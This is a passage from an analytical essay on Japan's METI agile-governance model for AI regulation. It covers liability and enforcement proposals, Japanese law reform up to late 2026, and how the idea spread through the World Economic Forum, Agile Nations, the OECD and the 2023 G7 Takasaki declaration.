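If investigators discover one cover-up in five, a company will come forward only if it then pays less than 20% of the full penalty. Raising the full penalty doesn't change that percentage, so it does not by itself make confession more attractive, although it does give companies a stronger reason to prevent violations. Raising the detection rate encourages both confession and prevention. This helps explain why METI also proposed financial rewards for whistleblowers, which it considered particularly important for detecting more AI-related fraud.

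METI's thinking about enforcement centers on cooperation. METI wanted an expert committee to investigate the causes of serious accidents caused by AI systems, and it expected the company involved to hold most of the evidence. It therefore proposed deferred prosecution agreements, under which prosecutors hold back charges while a company cooperates and improves its product. The authorities give up some punishment in return for information that can make later systems safer. The agreements give companies a reason to cooperate only if prosecution is a real possibility.

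### Liability and redress

Under Japanese civil law, an injured person usually has to show that someone was negligent. The Product Liability Act reduces this burden of proof, but METI noted that the Act does not apply to intangibles such as data and algorithms. METI also doubted that the term "defect" suits AI, because even a very safe statistical system will cause some accidents.

METI's alternative was strict liability, under which the provider compensates the victim whether or not anyone was at fault. The unmanned excavator from METI's construction case shows how this changes a company's incentives. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose the machine injures someone once in 20 years on average, and each injury causes ¥100 million of harm. The expected harm is

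¥100 million ÷ 20 = ¥5 million a year.

A tag reader that costs ¥1 million a year would prevent four in five of these injuries, reducing expected harm by ¥4 million a year. If the rules require only cameras, a contractor with working cameras may owe nothing after an accident, so the reader may save it nothing. Under strict liability, the contractor pays for every injury, so installing the reader would leave it ¥3 million a year better off, even if no official knew that tag readers existed.

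The contractor can use the same calculation to decide when to stop adding safeguards. If a further safeguard costs ¥3 million a year and would prevent only the remaining ¥1 million of expected harm, the contractor will leave it out and compensate the occasional victim. METI regarded this as the best balance between innovation and risk, though an injured worker might disagree.

All of this depends on being able to estimate how often accidents happen. METI thought strict liability for accidents that even leading specialists could not foresee would discourage innovation, and it proposed sparing companies that had taken precautions, reported promptly and cooperated. In 2022, METI combined these elements in one scheme based on strict criminal liability for those associated with an accident.

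| Kind of accident | What the company does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A foreseeable risk | Provides information and compensates the victims | The case closes |
| An unforeseeable event | Provides information, cooperates with investigators and promises improvements | Prosecutors defer charges, and a public fund compensates the victims |
| Either kind | Refuses to cooperate or breaks its promises | Prosecution, heavy fines and loss of certification |

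METI wrote that in the last case "substantial fines are to be imposed through prosecution". It also wanted public compensation and insurance so that victims would not depend on a company's solvency, and compared this to the relief Japan provides to people who suffer side effects from medicines. A public fund protects victims but also shifts part of the cost of new technology from its makers to everyone else.

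Criminal liability without fault is a severe proposal, and METI did not show that the threat would make companies more open. Engineers who fear prosecution may tell investigators less, especially before they know whether the authorities will treat the accident as foreseeable. METI partly acknowledged this risk in 2021, when it called for published guidelines on how prosecutors use their discretion.

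### Are non-binding rules part of the model?

In the model as METI describes it, goals are legally binding, and non-binding guidelines help companies meet them. In its 2022 example of how to divide the work, METI wrote that the level of the ultimate goals "is prescribed by regulations", while companies choose the methods. Companies that do not meet a legal goal face sanctions. The lack of penalties in a law such as the AI Promotion Act, as enacted in 2025, therefore reflects a choice Japan made in applying the model, rather than a requirement of the model.

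METI left room for that choice. It said firmly that penalties were needed but presented most of the specific measures as options that Japan "can" introduce or that are "worth considering". In a column on the future of the rule of law in the 2021 report, Inatani, the criminal law scholar in the group, maintained that statutes and courts would remain important but expected soft law and "coordinated enforcement more than judicial judgment" to become the dominant legal tools. To prevent arbitrary power, he wanted strong accountability, fair procedures and open disclosure by the companies that write the code. A reader of that column alone could reasonably conclude that METI wanted mostly soft law.

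Another practical obstacle was that much of METI's enforcement scheme needed legislation, whereas ministries can publish guidelines under their existing powers. In 2020 METI explained that Japanese law did not provide for punishing a company alongside the responsible individuals after a product accident, and did not link criminal punishment to administrative sanctions. A Supreme Court ruling in the Lockheed case, a bribery scandal of the 1970s, also cast doubt on bargaining in criminal justice. A government could therefore introduce flexible guidelines quickly, but would have to change criminal law to introduce the sanctions that hold companies to account. This would produce guidelines without sanctions, even if nobody intended that.

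### From METI's reports to general law reform

The principle soon spread beyond METI. In November 2021 the government set up the Digital Extraordinary Administrative Advisory Committee, chaired by the prime minister, to reform regulation and administration together. The committee adopted five principles, which the Cabinet approved on 24 December 2021 as part of its plan for a digital society. METI reported that, under the agile governance principle, regulations should focus on "the risks to be mitigated, or the performance to be achieved" and avoid rigid procedures, and that supervisors should make full use of data and keep updating the rules.

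METI noted that this principle was agile governance in a narrow sense, limited to regulation. It includes nothing equivalent to METI's proposals on sanctions or public participation, although METI reported that the committee's digital principles also aimed at a liability system combined with insurance. General law reform had adopted agile governance mainly as a way to modernise procedures, and a ministry could follow the principle without creating any new penalties.

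In June 2026, seven members of the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council, an advisory body in the Cabinet Office, called for regulation to move from detailed specifications to required performance (落合, 中室 and colleagues, 2026, *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見*). They insisted that this did not mean loosening regulation, and wrote that reform includes creating new rules and strengthening existing ones where the risk calls for it. The first author, the lawyer Takafumi Ochiai, had belonged to METI's Study Group since its first report.

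The members said that large foreign companies were already offering services through chatbots and AI agents without clearly establishing whether these complied with Japanese law, while companies that asked first could wait years for an answer. They listed legal obstacles in many fields, including traffic laws that affect walking robots and the Attorney Act, which affects AI for legal work. They also described a circular problem: a company needs a trial to collect evidence that its system is safe, but the ministry cannot allow the trial until it has that evidence.

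Japan created a regulatory sandbox in 2018 to solve this problem. It lets a company test a new technology with a limited number of participants for a limited time, and officials can use the data to revise the law. METI counted 13 approved projects by the end of November 2019. Unlike sandboxes that cover only finance, Japan's is open to proposals under any law. But in April 2026 Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for regulatory reform, told a parliamentary committee that it took about eight months on average to get from a first consultation to approval. About half of the approved companies started business within roughly a year of their trials. 落合 and colleagues reported that Kiuchi also acknowledged complaints about the paperwork. An eight-month wait may be acceptable for a delivery robot, but committee members described AI products as changing from month to month or even day to day, so the version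 being tested may be out of date before the trial begins.

To address the problem of vague goals, the members also proposed official lists of accepted methods, with an explicit statement that companies may propose others. The land ministry had done something similar in 2019 with a catalogue of 16 technologies for inspecting public infrastructure. The members also asked the government to consider how to give companies that follow its AI guidelines "a certain legal predictability" (in translation). This would be a limited form of safe harbour, because the members accepted that the government could not suspend enforcement altogether.

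The most useful example for courts, in their opinion, comes from self-driving cars. A government working group discussed when someone should face criminal liability for an accident. It wanted officials to describe, for each type of accident, when the person could have foreseen the danger and failed in a duty to prevent it, and to build the answers into vehicle safety standards. Judges would then have a much more definite standard to apply than "safe". This would also restore much of the detail that goal-based rules remove, in a form officials can revise more easily than a statute.

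落合 and colleagues took a view of enforcement similar to that in METI's reports. They called stronger enforcement an extremely important condition for making performance-based rules work. They also admitted that Japan's enforcement in digital technology and AI was not always adequate compared with other countries, and asked for better sanctions and more capacity to apply them. This matters because they also wanted some AI rules to operate in practice almost as after-the-fact regulation, which has fewer advance checks and so depends more on what officials can do after something goes wrong.

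The opinion had no legal force. The members said the council's formal recommendations, issued the same day, covered measures the government could prepare quickly, such as faster sandbox approvals. The harder work on sanctions was still only proposed.

### The late-2026 review and the liability panel

The council began a new round of work in November 2026. According to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*, it discussed easing rules that hinder AI and self-driving vehicles, and aimed to finish its recommendations around May 2027. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi asked it to focus on "an environment in which companies can take on new challenges". Ziegler (2026), in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz*, reported on 5 December that the government more broadly wanted to review over 16,000 laws, regulations and other rules to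 make room for AI.

A review of this size can follow METI's model or depart from it, depending on what replaces each rule. If a law requires a person to inspect a bridge by eye, officials can replace that requirement with a required level of accuracy and let a drone do the work, or they can delete it. Both changes remove an obstacle to AI, but only the first keeps the protection, so the number of rules the government changes will be a poor measure of success.

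A separate government panel of 12 experts is considering legal responsibility for AI and relief for people who suffer damage. It first met at the Digital Agency on 24 November 2026 and aims to report as early as June 2027, according to *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (Jiji Press, 2026). Its chair is Joji Shishido, a University of Tokyo law professor whom METI's reports list as George Shishido.

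The immediate reason is the spread of AI agents, which carry out several tasks from one simple instruction. If an agent buys something its user did not want, or fails to cancel a hotel booking, current law does not make clear whether the user, the service provider or the developer is responsible. Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister for digital transformation, told the panel that he hoped for a system without a "vacuum of responsibility".

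METI had described much the same gap in July 2020 and, over the next two years, proposed ways to close it. More than six years after the first report, the government was only beginning to discuss who should compensate victims. Even if both groups keep to their schedules, the recommendations for easing rules will come out first, and any new liability law would then have to pass parliament. Until it does, a victim who cannot prove negligence may have no one to claim from, and companies will have weaker financial reasons to look for dangers that the rules do not mention.

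## How the idea travelled through the World Economic Forum, Agile Nations and the OECD

While Japan was slow to change its liability law, METI promoted agile governance abroad. It worked mainly with partners that already had similar ideas: the World Economic Forum, which brings together business and political leaders; the OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries; and six other governments. METI took the name "agile governance" from the Forum, and its own reports then circulated among officials who already knew one another. Japan's influence is hard to measure because several of the people abroad who praised or cited the reports were METI's partners.

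### The Forum's version came first

The Forum launched its agile governance initiative in January 2018. *How governance is changing in the 4IR* (Elmi and Davis, 2018), the article announcing it, argued that it was partly unfair to call governments slow, since new technologies are hard for any organisation to predict. It called for governments to share the work with companies and civil society. Its examples included MindLab, a policy laboratory that Denmark set up in 2002; Sweden's trials of self-driving cars in Gothenburg; and the Partnership on AI, an industry group that develops good practice for its members.

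The World Economic Forum's *Agile Governance* (2018), the white paper behind the initiative, defined the term as "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policymaking" and added that governments no longer make policy alone. Both of METI's pillars, repeated revision and the multistakeholder approach, are recognisable here.

In its April 2021 slides on its second report, METI credited the World Economic Forum's white paper with pointing out that governance has several layers and that many groups should take part. But METI objected that the Forum had not shown concretely how to put this into practice. It presented its own report as the answer and called it one of the most advanced analyses in the world.

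By then, however, the Forum had published a practical toolkit for regulators with METI's help. The Forum's expert group on the subject, the Global Future Council on Agile Governance, had been working on it since at least January 2019, when the group's co-chairs described agile governance as still "in its infancy" (World Economic Forum, 2019). The Forum produced the toolkit, *Agile Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (World Economic Forum, 2020), with the UK government and published it in December 2020, about three months before METI's English draft came out.

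The toolkit covers seven techniques. Regulators look ahead for new technologies, set outcomes instead of methods, allow experiments, use data to monitor and enforce, let industry partly govern itself, coordinate with other regulators at home, and work with those abroad. Most of this overlaps with what METI proposed in 2020, and the Forum saw some of the same weaknesses. Companies may lack the ability or motive to work out how to meet a goal, and regulators may struggle to tell whether a company has met it.

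The Forum wrote that the toolkit was "not a good-practice guide", because in many cases too little was known about the effects of these techniques to recommend them. Its figures mostly measured what businesses thought. In one UK study, 92% of the businesses surveyed expected to lose revenue if regulators failed to keep up with disruptive change over the next two to three years. This survey gives a reason to want better regulation, but it doesn't show that agile regulation is better.

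### How METI's model differs

METI's model is broader than the Forum's. The Forum's white paper was about policymaking, and its toolkit covered only the requirements that governments place on businesses. The layers in METI's model also include companies, markets and communities.

The Forum and METI also treated goals differently. The Forum counted stability for companies as an advantage of goal-based rules, because governments set the goals "for the long term". A few months later, METI based its second report on the expectation that goals change. The outer loop, which revisits those goals, is METI's main addition to the Forum's idea.

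The third difference is when rules become binding. The Forum suggested steering a new technology with guidance, codes of practice and voluntary standards, then writing the rules into regulation "as the technology reaches full maturity". METI's 2020 design put the goals in law. The Forum's sequence is sensible for a technology that settles down, since officials avoid committing to rules they don't yet understand. But a technology that keeps changing may never reach maturity, so a government following this sequence could postpone binding rules indefinitely without deciding against them.

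METI also drew on earlier work for the outer loop. In METI's *Society5.0における新たなガバナンスモデル検討会 第14回 議事録* (2021), the minutes of the Study Group's meeting on 1 September, an unnamed member says the double loop grew out of an idea from the DEOS Association. DEOS, or Dependability Engineering for Open Systems, is a field concerned with keeping computer systems reliable while their surroundings change. This is one member's account, but it fits the model, which treats a society's rules much as an engineer treats a system that must keep running during repairs.

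Another member was preparing a small trial with companies and local governments, drawing on American deferred prosecution agreements and a British approach called Ethical Business Regulation. METI therefore took a name from Geneva and ideas about enforcement from the United States and Britain. By the first member's account, it also added a cycle with roots in Japanese engineering.

### The people who worked on both sides

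The Forum's Japanese branch, the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Japan, in effect exchanged leaders with METI in 2021. Chizuru Suga ran the centre until June and promoted agile governance there. In July Suga took over the METI division that served as the Study Group's secretariat. The centre's new head, Yamamuro, had spent 15 years at METI and attended the September meeting as an observer.

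METI staff also worked on the Forum's toolkit. Its list of contributors includes Habuka, who led METI's reports; Nishiyama, the former METI bureau chief; and a project specialist from the Japan centre. Teams from METI, Japan's financial regulator and its transport ministry helped test the framework. The toolkit cites METI's 2020 report twice, once to illustrate how governments promote goal-based rules and once as an example of a national strategy for more flexible regulation. Both passages also mention other governments, including the UK, which had published its own strategy in June 2019.

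METI staff contributed to the toolkit, so its citations of METI are not independent endorsements. There is nothing improper in this, since officials who want to spread an idea have to work with people elsewhere, and the Forum exists to connect governments with business.

Much of what foreign readers know about the model comes from Habuka, who was METI's coordinator for international work on governance strategy in 2021. The Forum named Habuka in its "Agile 50". Habuka now promotes the model as a scholar, a consultant and a director of an association, and so has a professional interest in its success. Habuka's account of what METI intended is just as valuable despite that interest, but claims that the model works, or that other countries have adopted it, need support from people who don't share it.

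### Agile Nations

METI and agencies from Canada, Denmark, Italy, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed the Agile Nations Charter on 25 November 2020. The charter created a network to help companies introduce innovations across all seven countries while keeping protections for citizens and the environment. Members agreed to promote nine practices at home, including watching for new risks, focusing rules on outcomes, letting companies run trials, and intervening when rules were not achieving their purpose.

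The charter commits its members to little. It has no legal force, and members accept that other policies will sometimes take priority. A member can opt out of any joint project as long as it takes part in at least one. The charter was to run for two years, with the OECD and the Forum as observers.

Ministers presented the network on 9 December 2020 at a panel that the Forum and the OECD organised. Facebook, IBM, Sherlock Biosciences, Siemens, Suade Labs and Volvo welcomed it there, according to the World Economic Forum's *Nations Sign First Agreement to Unlock Potential of Emerging Tech* (2020). The Forum's toolkit, which came out the same month, had contributors from three of these companies (Facebook, IBM and Suade Labs) and from all seven governments.

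The members agreed on ten projects in October 2021, and the UK government's *Agile Nations* (2022) described the projects' progress up to March 2022. Most of the results were preparatory. Denmark had surveyed members on how they run regulatory sandboxes and similar trials. A group led by Canada had held four workshops on digital credentials and picked one use to explore further. Another group had met seven times to discuss sharing information about risky air cargo. Britain, Canada and Singapore were drafting a statement of intent on the security of internet-connected household devices. The UAE's project, which was the closest to a new rule, aimed to write a national policy by July 2022 on growing food with treated sewage water.

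It would be unfair to expect much more after five months, and the UK said it had spent the first half of its term as chair setting up the network. The division of work, shown in the table, is more revealing. The table counts each country's part in the ten projects as the UK government described them, with Dubai agencies listed under the UAE.

| Country | Projects led | Supported | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
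| United Kingdom | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Canada | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Singapore | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| UAE | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Italy | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Japan | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Japan took part in one project, the minimum the charter allows, although Canada's project on technical standards also contacted the standards bodies of all seven countries. Japan's project was an "Agile Governance Guidebook", which only the UAE supported. The first step was to publish the draft of METI's third report for comment, and the final guidebook was due in summer 2023. Japan's contribution was therefore largely work the Study Group was already doing.

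According to the UK government, the guidebook would give the other members' activities a theoretical background. Two of the other projects, one led by Denmark and the other by Britain, dealt with experiments with regulation and ways to anticipate new technology, which are both central to METI's model. But Japan had no listed role in either project. If members had been using the Japanese framework to organise their work, METI would probably have been involved in both.

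The Government of Canada's web page *Agile Nations*, dated October 2025, still describes the 2021 programme and lists no later one. Cooperation may have continued without new announcements, but the page does not indicate that the network grew beyond its seven founders.

### The OECD Recommendation

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council for Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation*, which ministers adopted on 6 October 2021, has a higher political status. It is not legally binding, but it is a political commitment, and the OECD expects governments that adhere to it to do their best to carry it out.

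The OECD asked governments to keep assessing rules after they take effect, rather than only once beforehand. It recommended that they consult the public and small companies from an early stage, monitor each rule's effects and revise it as evidence comes in. Guidance published with the Recommendation accepts that analyses may become more frequent but "sometimes less thorough". The OECD also wanted ministries to work together and governments to cooperate across borders, because many new products fall under several authorities.

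The OECD favoured rules that set outcomes rather than prescribe methods, and it supported supervised trials of new products. It asked governments to plan for enforcement when they draft a law, including the data that inspectors will need. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Unpacking the OECD Recommendation on Agile Regulatory Governance* (2021) described the Recommendation as a signal that the OECD values regulation focused on promoting innovation. That is accurate, but the Recommendation contains more safeguards than this description suggests.

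The most important safeguards concern non-binding rules. The OECD supports these rules only "under the condition that corresponding outcomes can be appropriately monitored". According to its guidance, they may suit the early stages of a technology but "should not become a default option". A government that chooses them should have evidence for the choice and explain it from the outset. Its interests and those of companies need to be sufficiently aligned, and officials need to understand precisely why companies would take part. Officials also need timely access to data on the results and credible sanctions for misconduct.

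A government that cites agility as a reason for voluntary rules is not following the OECD's version of agile governance if it has no way to monitor those rules or no sanctions in reserve.

Some of the model's promoters in METI's own circle had the same worry well before Japan passed its AI law. At the September 2021 meeting, five weeks before ministers adopted the Recommendation, Suga warned that agile governance could lead to masses of unenforceable guidelines. One member feared "agile governance wash", in which companies advertise the model without practising it, as in greenwashing, and wanted criteria for identifying it. Another suggested using hard law to create certification and sanctions, to give large companies, including global ones, a reason to take part.

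The OECD also dealt more directly than METI with the danger that companies would capture their regulators. Its guidance suggests a time limit and independent oversight when a government exempts a company from a rule for a trial. The OECD acknowledges that flexible rules give officials more discretion, which can reduce predictability and legal protection. To address this, it recommends continuous public involvement, close monitoring and enough power for authorities to investigate.

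Little in the OECD's text is recognisably Japanese. The OECD's regulatory policy committee discussed a concept note on the subject in November 2019, eight months before METI published its first report, although METI was circulating a draft by January 2020. The guidance cites only the OECD's own work. Its slogan, that governments should move from "regulate and forget" to "adapt and learn", also appears in the Forum's 2020 toolkit, to which two OECD officials contributed. The OECD wanted governments to review rules and performance indicators regularly, but it proposed nothing like METI's outer loop for revising the goals.

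The committee had five years, until October 2026, to report on how governments were using the Recommendation. The OECD's *Regulatory experimentation* (2024) advised governments on running trials as part of carrying out the Recommendation. Such advice helps governments that want to act, but it does not measure how many have done so or whether their rules improved.

### What the evidence of influence shows

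METI wanted influence abroad partly for strategic reasons. In September 2021, one member of the Study Group asked how Japan would benefit from the foreign interest in its work. Another noted that the EU's proposed AI rules would take three to five years to come into force. This member argued that if Japan drew up a complete legal design within three years, it could respond to the EU's concerns about AI and still justify taking a different approach.

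Habuka told the same meeting that the second report had drawn a strong response from overseas. The English draft had attracted about 11,000 visits from around the world in two weeks, and METI had received about 30 invitations to speak. These figures show that METI found an audience, which is unusual for a ministry's report on regulatory theory. They don't show how many people read it, since one person can visit several times and a visit may last a few seconds. The minutes also don't record which page people visited, and METI's April slides gave a breakdown of visits to a LinkedIn post. Some of the talks were at events in Japan, and an invitation to speak is better evidence of the host's curiosity than of a change in policy.

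The slides also included praise. A deputy director-general of the Danish Business Authority wrote that "sometimes you have to go to the other side of the world" for good inspiration. The chair of Sweden's committee on technological innovation and ethics called the report "great input" to Swedish work. Neither named anything that Denmark or Sweden would do differently. The Danish agency had signed the Agile Nations Charter with METI four months earlier, and one of its deputy directors-general had contributed to the Forum's toolkit alongside Habuka. Another compliment came from someone who had worked on agile governance at the Forum.

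According to the slides, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation went further, calling the first report the most comprehensive and sophisticated so far on governing a digital society. The director knew the field, so the judgement carries weight, but it concerns the quality of the analysis, and governments often admire a report without acting on it.

METI's most specific claim in the slides is that the UK produced a document analysing its own regulations with the framework from the first Japanese report. If so, METI's ideas would have influenced how British officials examined British law. However, the slides do not include the document's title or date, or any example of a rule that Britain changed afterwards, so it is unclear whether the analysis led to reform.

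The Forum's account of Rwanda's drone regulations is an example of stronger evidence. Rwanda's civil aviation authority worked with the Forum to replace prescriptive rules with acceptable levels of risk, and required manufacturers and operators to show how they would meet them. The Forum reported that new businesses had since started delivering medical products and inspecting infrastructure. The Forum had an interest in the result, but its account identifies the authority, the rule and the change. METI's slides and the September minutes contain no comparable case for the Japanese reports.

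Foreign officials did point to one Japanese example of agile regulation, but it came from another ministry. In *Here's how agile governance could help manage global uncertainty* (2021), Callanan, the British minister responsible for Agile Nations, and Dušek, a managing director at the Forum, praised Japan's approach to self-driving cars. The transport ministry exempts test vehicles from ordinary requirements, agrees voluntary technical requirements with industry, and revises them using data from the trials. It sets final rules only once the technology is widespread. Callanan and Dušek credited this approach with helping Honda to test its cars in Japan. The example may have spread more easily than a theory covering the whole of society because it was already in use and officials could explain it briefly.

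METI's own Study Group was short of such cases, and the model had attracted foreign attention before there were many examples of it in practice. In September 2021, one member proposed that the group collect success stories, and create some if none existed. Other members reported that businesses found the reports hard to follow and wanted to know what they would gain from the model.

The best evidence of Japanese influence concerns the international agenda. The OECD used "governance innovation", a phrase from the 2019 G20 statement, as the title of a global conference in January 2020, which more than 200 experts attended. *Agile Nations*, the OECD's account of how the network began, starts with that conference and the cooperation with the Forum that followed. Japan helped to get the subject discussed and was present when others acted on it. In 2022, METI claimed little more than this, writing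 that the toolkit, the network and the Recommendation had appeared "around the same time" as its own reports.

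## Agile governance in G7 statements

METI used Japan's 2023 G7 presidency to get agile governance into a text that other governments would adopt. The G7's digital ministers mentioned the idea in their declaration at Takasaki in April, but they left out most of what would make it work.

### A task force that started from METI's ideas

Planning began in 2022. According to METI's *Society5.0 における新たなガバナンスモデル検討会 第 18 回 議事録* (2022), the minutes of the Study Group's 28 December meeting, a METI official named Iino told members that the aim was an agreement among G7 ministers. METI wanted the proposal to come from a group that included the private sector, because it thought this would improve the proposal's legitimacy and content.

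The group started from METI's ideas. The World Economic Forum and Habuka wrote the discussion draft. Habuka told the December meeting that the draft condensed the Study Group's three years of work into a set of principles.

The World Economic Forum's Japan centre ran the secretariat. According to the Forum's *Five Years of the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Japan* (2023), METI had co-founded the centre, and in July 2022 the Forum's centres launched a team to shape the G7's agenda. METI was therefore involved in both the draft and the secretariat, and it hosted the ministers' meeting that received the result with two other ministries.

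The Task Force on Governance for a Digitalized Society began work in March 2023 and published its principles in April. The Forum described the task force's members as experts and practitioners from G7 countries. They took part as individuals and did not represent their governments. The University of Exeter's *Exeter expert advising G7 ministers on governance innovation for “disruptive” technology* names Professor Mimi Zou as one of three British delegates. The other two were senior representatives of the London Stock Exchange Group and the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates lawyers. METI described the members as experts and industry representatives and did not mention consumer groups or trade unions.

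### What the task force recommended

The task force's *Governance Principles for a Society Based on Cyber-Physical Systems* gave a new reason for agile governance. METI had mainly argued that technology changes too fast for detailed statutes. The task force began with the power that designers of cyber-physical systems have to decide what other people can do, for example which drivers may enter a street or which patients get an appointment first. It called this "architectural power" and expected that most people could not avoid it.

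The task force argued that software that controls people's behaviour works much like a law. A law is legitimate partly because the people it affects can argue about it, both when legislators write it and when someone challenges it. The task force concluded that those who build and run such software, including private companies, owe the public due process, meaning fair procedures in the use of power. It said they should evaluate the effects of their systems, listen to the people affected and keep the systems up to date. It thus presented METI's cycle of revision as a form of due process.

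The due process argument gives companies a reason to consult people who are not their customers, which METI's argument about speed does not. It was also useful for diplomacy. At the December meeting, one Study Group member predicted that due process would appeal to countries with continental European legal systems as well as those with English or American ones.

But due process usually requires someone other than the powerful party to decide whether the procedure was fair, and the task force relied heavily on companies evaluating themselves. One Study Group member had pointed out that due process traditionally protects people from surprise as well as from arbitrary power. Because rules that change too often make it hard to plan, the member argued, agile governance could itself undermine due process. This member wanted those who change the rules to give notice and explanations, and to compensate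 people who suffer unexpected losses. Another participant accepted that there was a trade-off between speed and wide consultation.

Another member asked what would happen if a process looked equal but most participants deferred to the strongest one. The reply was that people should be able to go to court over unfair procedures for setting standards or certifying products. The member doubted that this would work in Japan, where courts need something more specific than an abstract appeal to agile governance or due process.

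The task force's main recommendations went well beyond consultation. It wanted:

- companies to govern their systems actively and in good faith
- experts and digital tools to help citizens take part
- governments to follow the OECD's 2021 Recommendation on agile regulation
- a reliable way to check individual systems and how they interact
- effective sanctions and suitable rules on liability
- legal remedies for people wrongly left out of decisions about systems that significantly affect them

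The task force suggested either strict liability or a rule requiring the company to prove it was not negligent. Like METI, it also suggested deferred prosecution agreements.

The published version was weaker than the December draft in three respects. It dropped the draft's heading on judicial review of due process, though it kept a right to legal remedies. It did not mention insurance, which the draft had included in its heading on sanctions and liability. It also called on governments to consider national policies and international cooperation, whereas the draft had called for a global rule of law. The proposal still included enforcement and redress when it reached the ministers.

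### What ministers agreed at Takasaki

The task force presented its recommendations on 28 April at a summit that METI and the Forum held in Gunma Prefecture. The ministers met nearby over the next two days and adopted their declaration on 30 April.

The G7 ministers acknowledged "the need for agile, more distributed and multi-stakeholder governance and legal frameworks". They said these frameworks should put democracy, human rights, due process and the rule of law into practice, and that governments should also make use of the opportunities innovation brings.

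In the next, more cautious sentence, the ministers acknowledged "the need for a possible common approach", based on the task force's input. They also recognised a need to consider stakeholders' suggestions in related G7 work, but did not endorse the principles or promise to adopt a common approach.

METI's *“G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma” Held* (2023) reported an agreement on "innovation friendly governance", which it also called the "five principles of agile governance": the rule of law, appropriate procedures, democracy, respect for human rights and the use of opportunities for innovation. All five ideas are in the declaration, but the ministers did not call them principles of agile governance or use the phrase "innovation friendly governance".

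The other two host ministries described the passage differently. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma* (2023) lists "innovation friendly governance (agile governance)" among the main points. The Digital Agency's *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting in Takasaki, Gumma* (2023) refers to innovation-friendly governance but omits the word "agile".

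These differences affect how much weight innovation receives. In the ministers' sentence, the frameworks exist to put legal and democratic values into practice, with innovation pursued at the same time. In METI's summary, innovation is one of five principles, and the approach is named after it. A reader of the Japanese summaries could easily conclude that the G7 had endorsed lighter rules, but the declaration does not support that conclusion.

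The declaration also states each of the five ideas in less detail than the task force's text. The task force wanted the rule of law to bind both governments and private companies that hold architectural power, but the ministers did not specify whose power it should restrain. They also dropped the due process duties to evaluate systems, respond to those affected and make changes.

The task force wanted to build fair procedures for software into democratic institutions, and to adapt those institutions where necessary. It also wanted the designers of code and algorithms to have reasons consistent with human rights. The ministers kept only the general commitments to democracy and human rights. The position on innovation changed least, since METI, the task force and the ministers all wanted society to benefit from new technology.

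The practical parts of the model fared worse, as the table shows.

| Part of the model | METI's reports | Task force | Takasaki passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revising methods | A repeated cycle of design, operation and evaluation | Operators evaluate and update their systems | The word "agile" |
| Revising goals | An outer loop that re-examines goals | No equivalent procedure | No procedure |
| Participation | Government, companies, individuals and communities | Meaningful, inclusive involvement, with expert help | The word "multi-stakeholder" |
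| Outside checks | Audits and certification where the risk warrants them | Checks on systems and their interactions | None |
| Enforcement | Large fines, liability and deferred prosecution | Effective sanctions and liability | None |
| Redress | Complaints, mediation, courts and insurance | Legal remedies and online dispute resolution | None beyond the general reference to due process |

The ministers could have added a sentence on sanctions or redress to the agile governance passage without making it much longer, although a short declaration had to omit some of the report. They did address enforcement in their section on digital competition, where they called for using existing enforcement tools and developing new rules to deal with entrenched market power.

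### What the passage requires of a government

The passage's strongest commitment is to consider stakeholders' suggestions. It does not require governments to change any law or policy, and it sets no deadline, measure of progress or duty to report back.

The ministers committed to much more on another Japanese proposal, Data Free Flow with Trust, which aims to let data move between countries while protecting privacy and security. They endorsed a new body to put it into practice, agreed priorities in an annex and promised to report on progress. The Digital Agency described the new arrangement as having a permanent secretariat. The declaration has five annexes, on data flows, future networks, secure infrastructure, the open internet and AI tools, but none on agile governance.

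METI reported one specific follow-up. Its minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, told the other ministers that Japan would build on the task force's proposal by holding talks on how to govern digital technology. This plan did not call for action by the other six countries.

### How countries with different laws could sign it

The G7 governments disagreed about whether AI rules should be binding. Habuka described the split in *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS before the summit. France, Germany and Italy were preparing to apply the EU's AI Act, and Canada had proposed its own binding law. Japan and the United Kingdom preferred guidelines combined with rules for particular sectors. Habuka grouped the United States with Japan and the United Kingdom at the time, but thought it might move towards binding rules if Congress passed a bill on algorithms.

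Habuka argued that the two groups had much in common, although they differed in legal force. Both accepted the OECD's AI principles, including safety, fairness and accountability. Both recommended or required impact assessments, record-keeping and information for the people affected. Even the proposed binding laws left many details open, such as how to explain an algorithm in plain language or measure a risk that is hard to quantify.

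This suggested a way for governments to cooperate without first settling the argument about binding law. They could begin by sharing examples of AI accidents and successful safeguards, then develop common standards, and eventually accept one another's certificates or impact assessments.

The Takasaki declaration takes a similar approach. In the section on AI, the ministers accepted that "policy instruments" for trustworthy AI "may vary across G7 members". They supported international standards and tools that would make assessments of AI systems comparable. The passage on agile governance allows just as much variation, because "governance and legal frameworks" can include both a statute with fines and a voluntary guideline.

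Such broad wording is defensible, because the ministers might have agreed on nothing if Japan had insisted on voluntary rules or the Europeans on binding ones. A company that sells in both Japan and France benefits if one safety test can satisfy both countries. The wording also lists due process and human rights as aims of agile governance, so anyone who faces a purely deregulatory version can cite a text that Japan helped to write.

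It can be argued that the wording is empty because it rules out so little. A government could license AI developers, publish advice or leave its existing laws alone, all consistently with the passage. It might have trouble defending rules that it made in secret and refused to revise, but the G7 set up no way to check even for this. Outsiders cannot use the passage to judge whether a government is governing well.

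The second argument is stronger for the agile governance passage itself. Most of the practical benefit came from the section on AI, where the ministers endorsed an action plan for making AI governance tools work together across borders. That section does not use the word "agile", but it calls for policies that are "risk-based and forward-looking" and suited to the context in which people use AI. These ideas resemble METI's, but the resemblance doesn't show that METI persuaded anyone, because the ministers based their approach on OECD principles from 2019, the year before METI's first report.

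### Agile ideas in the Hiroshima AI Process

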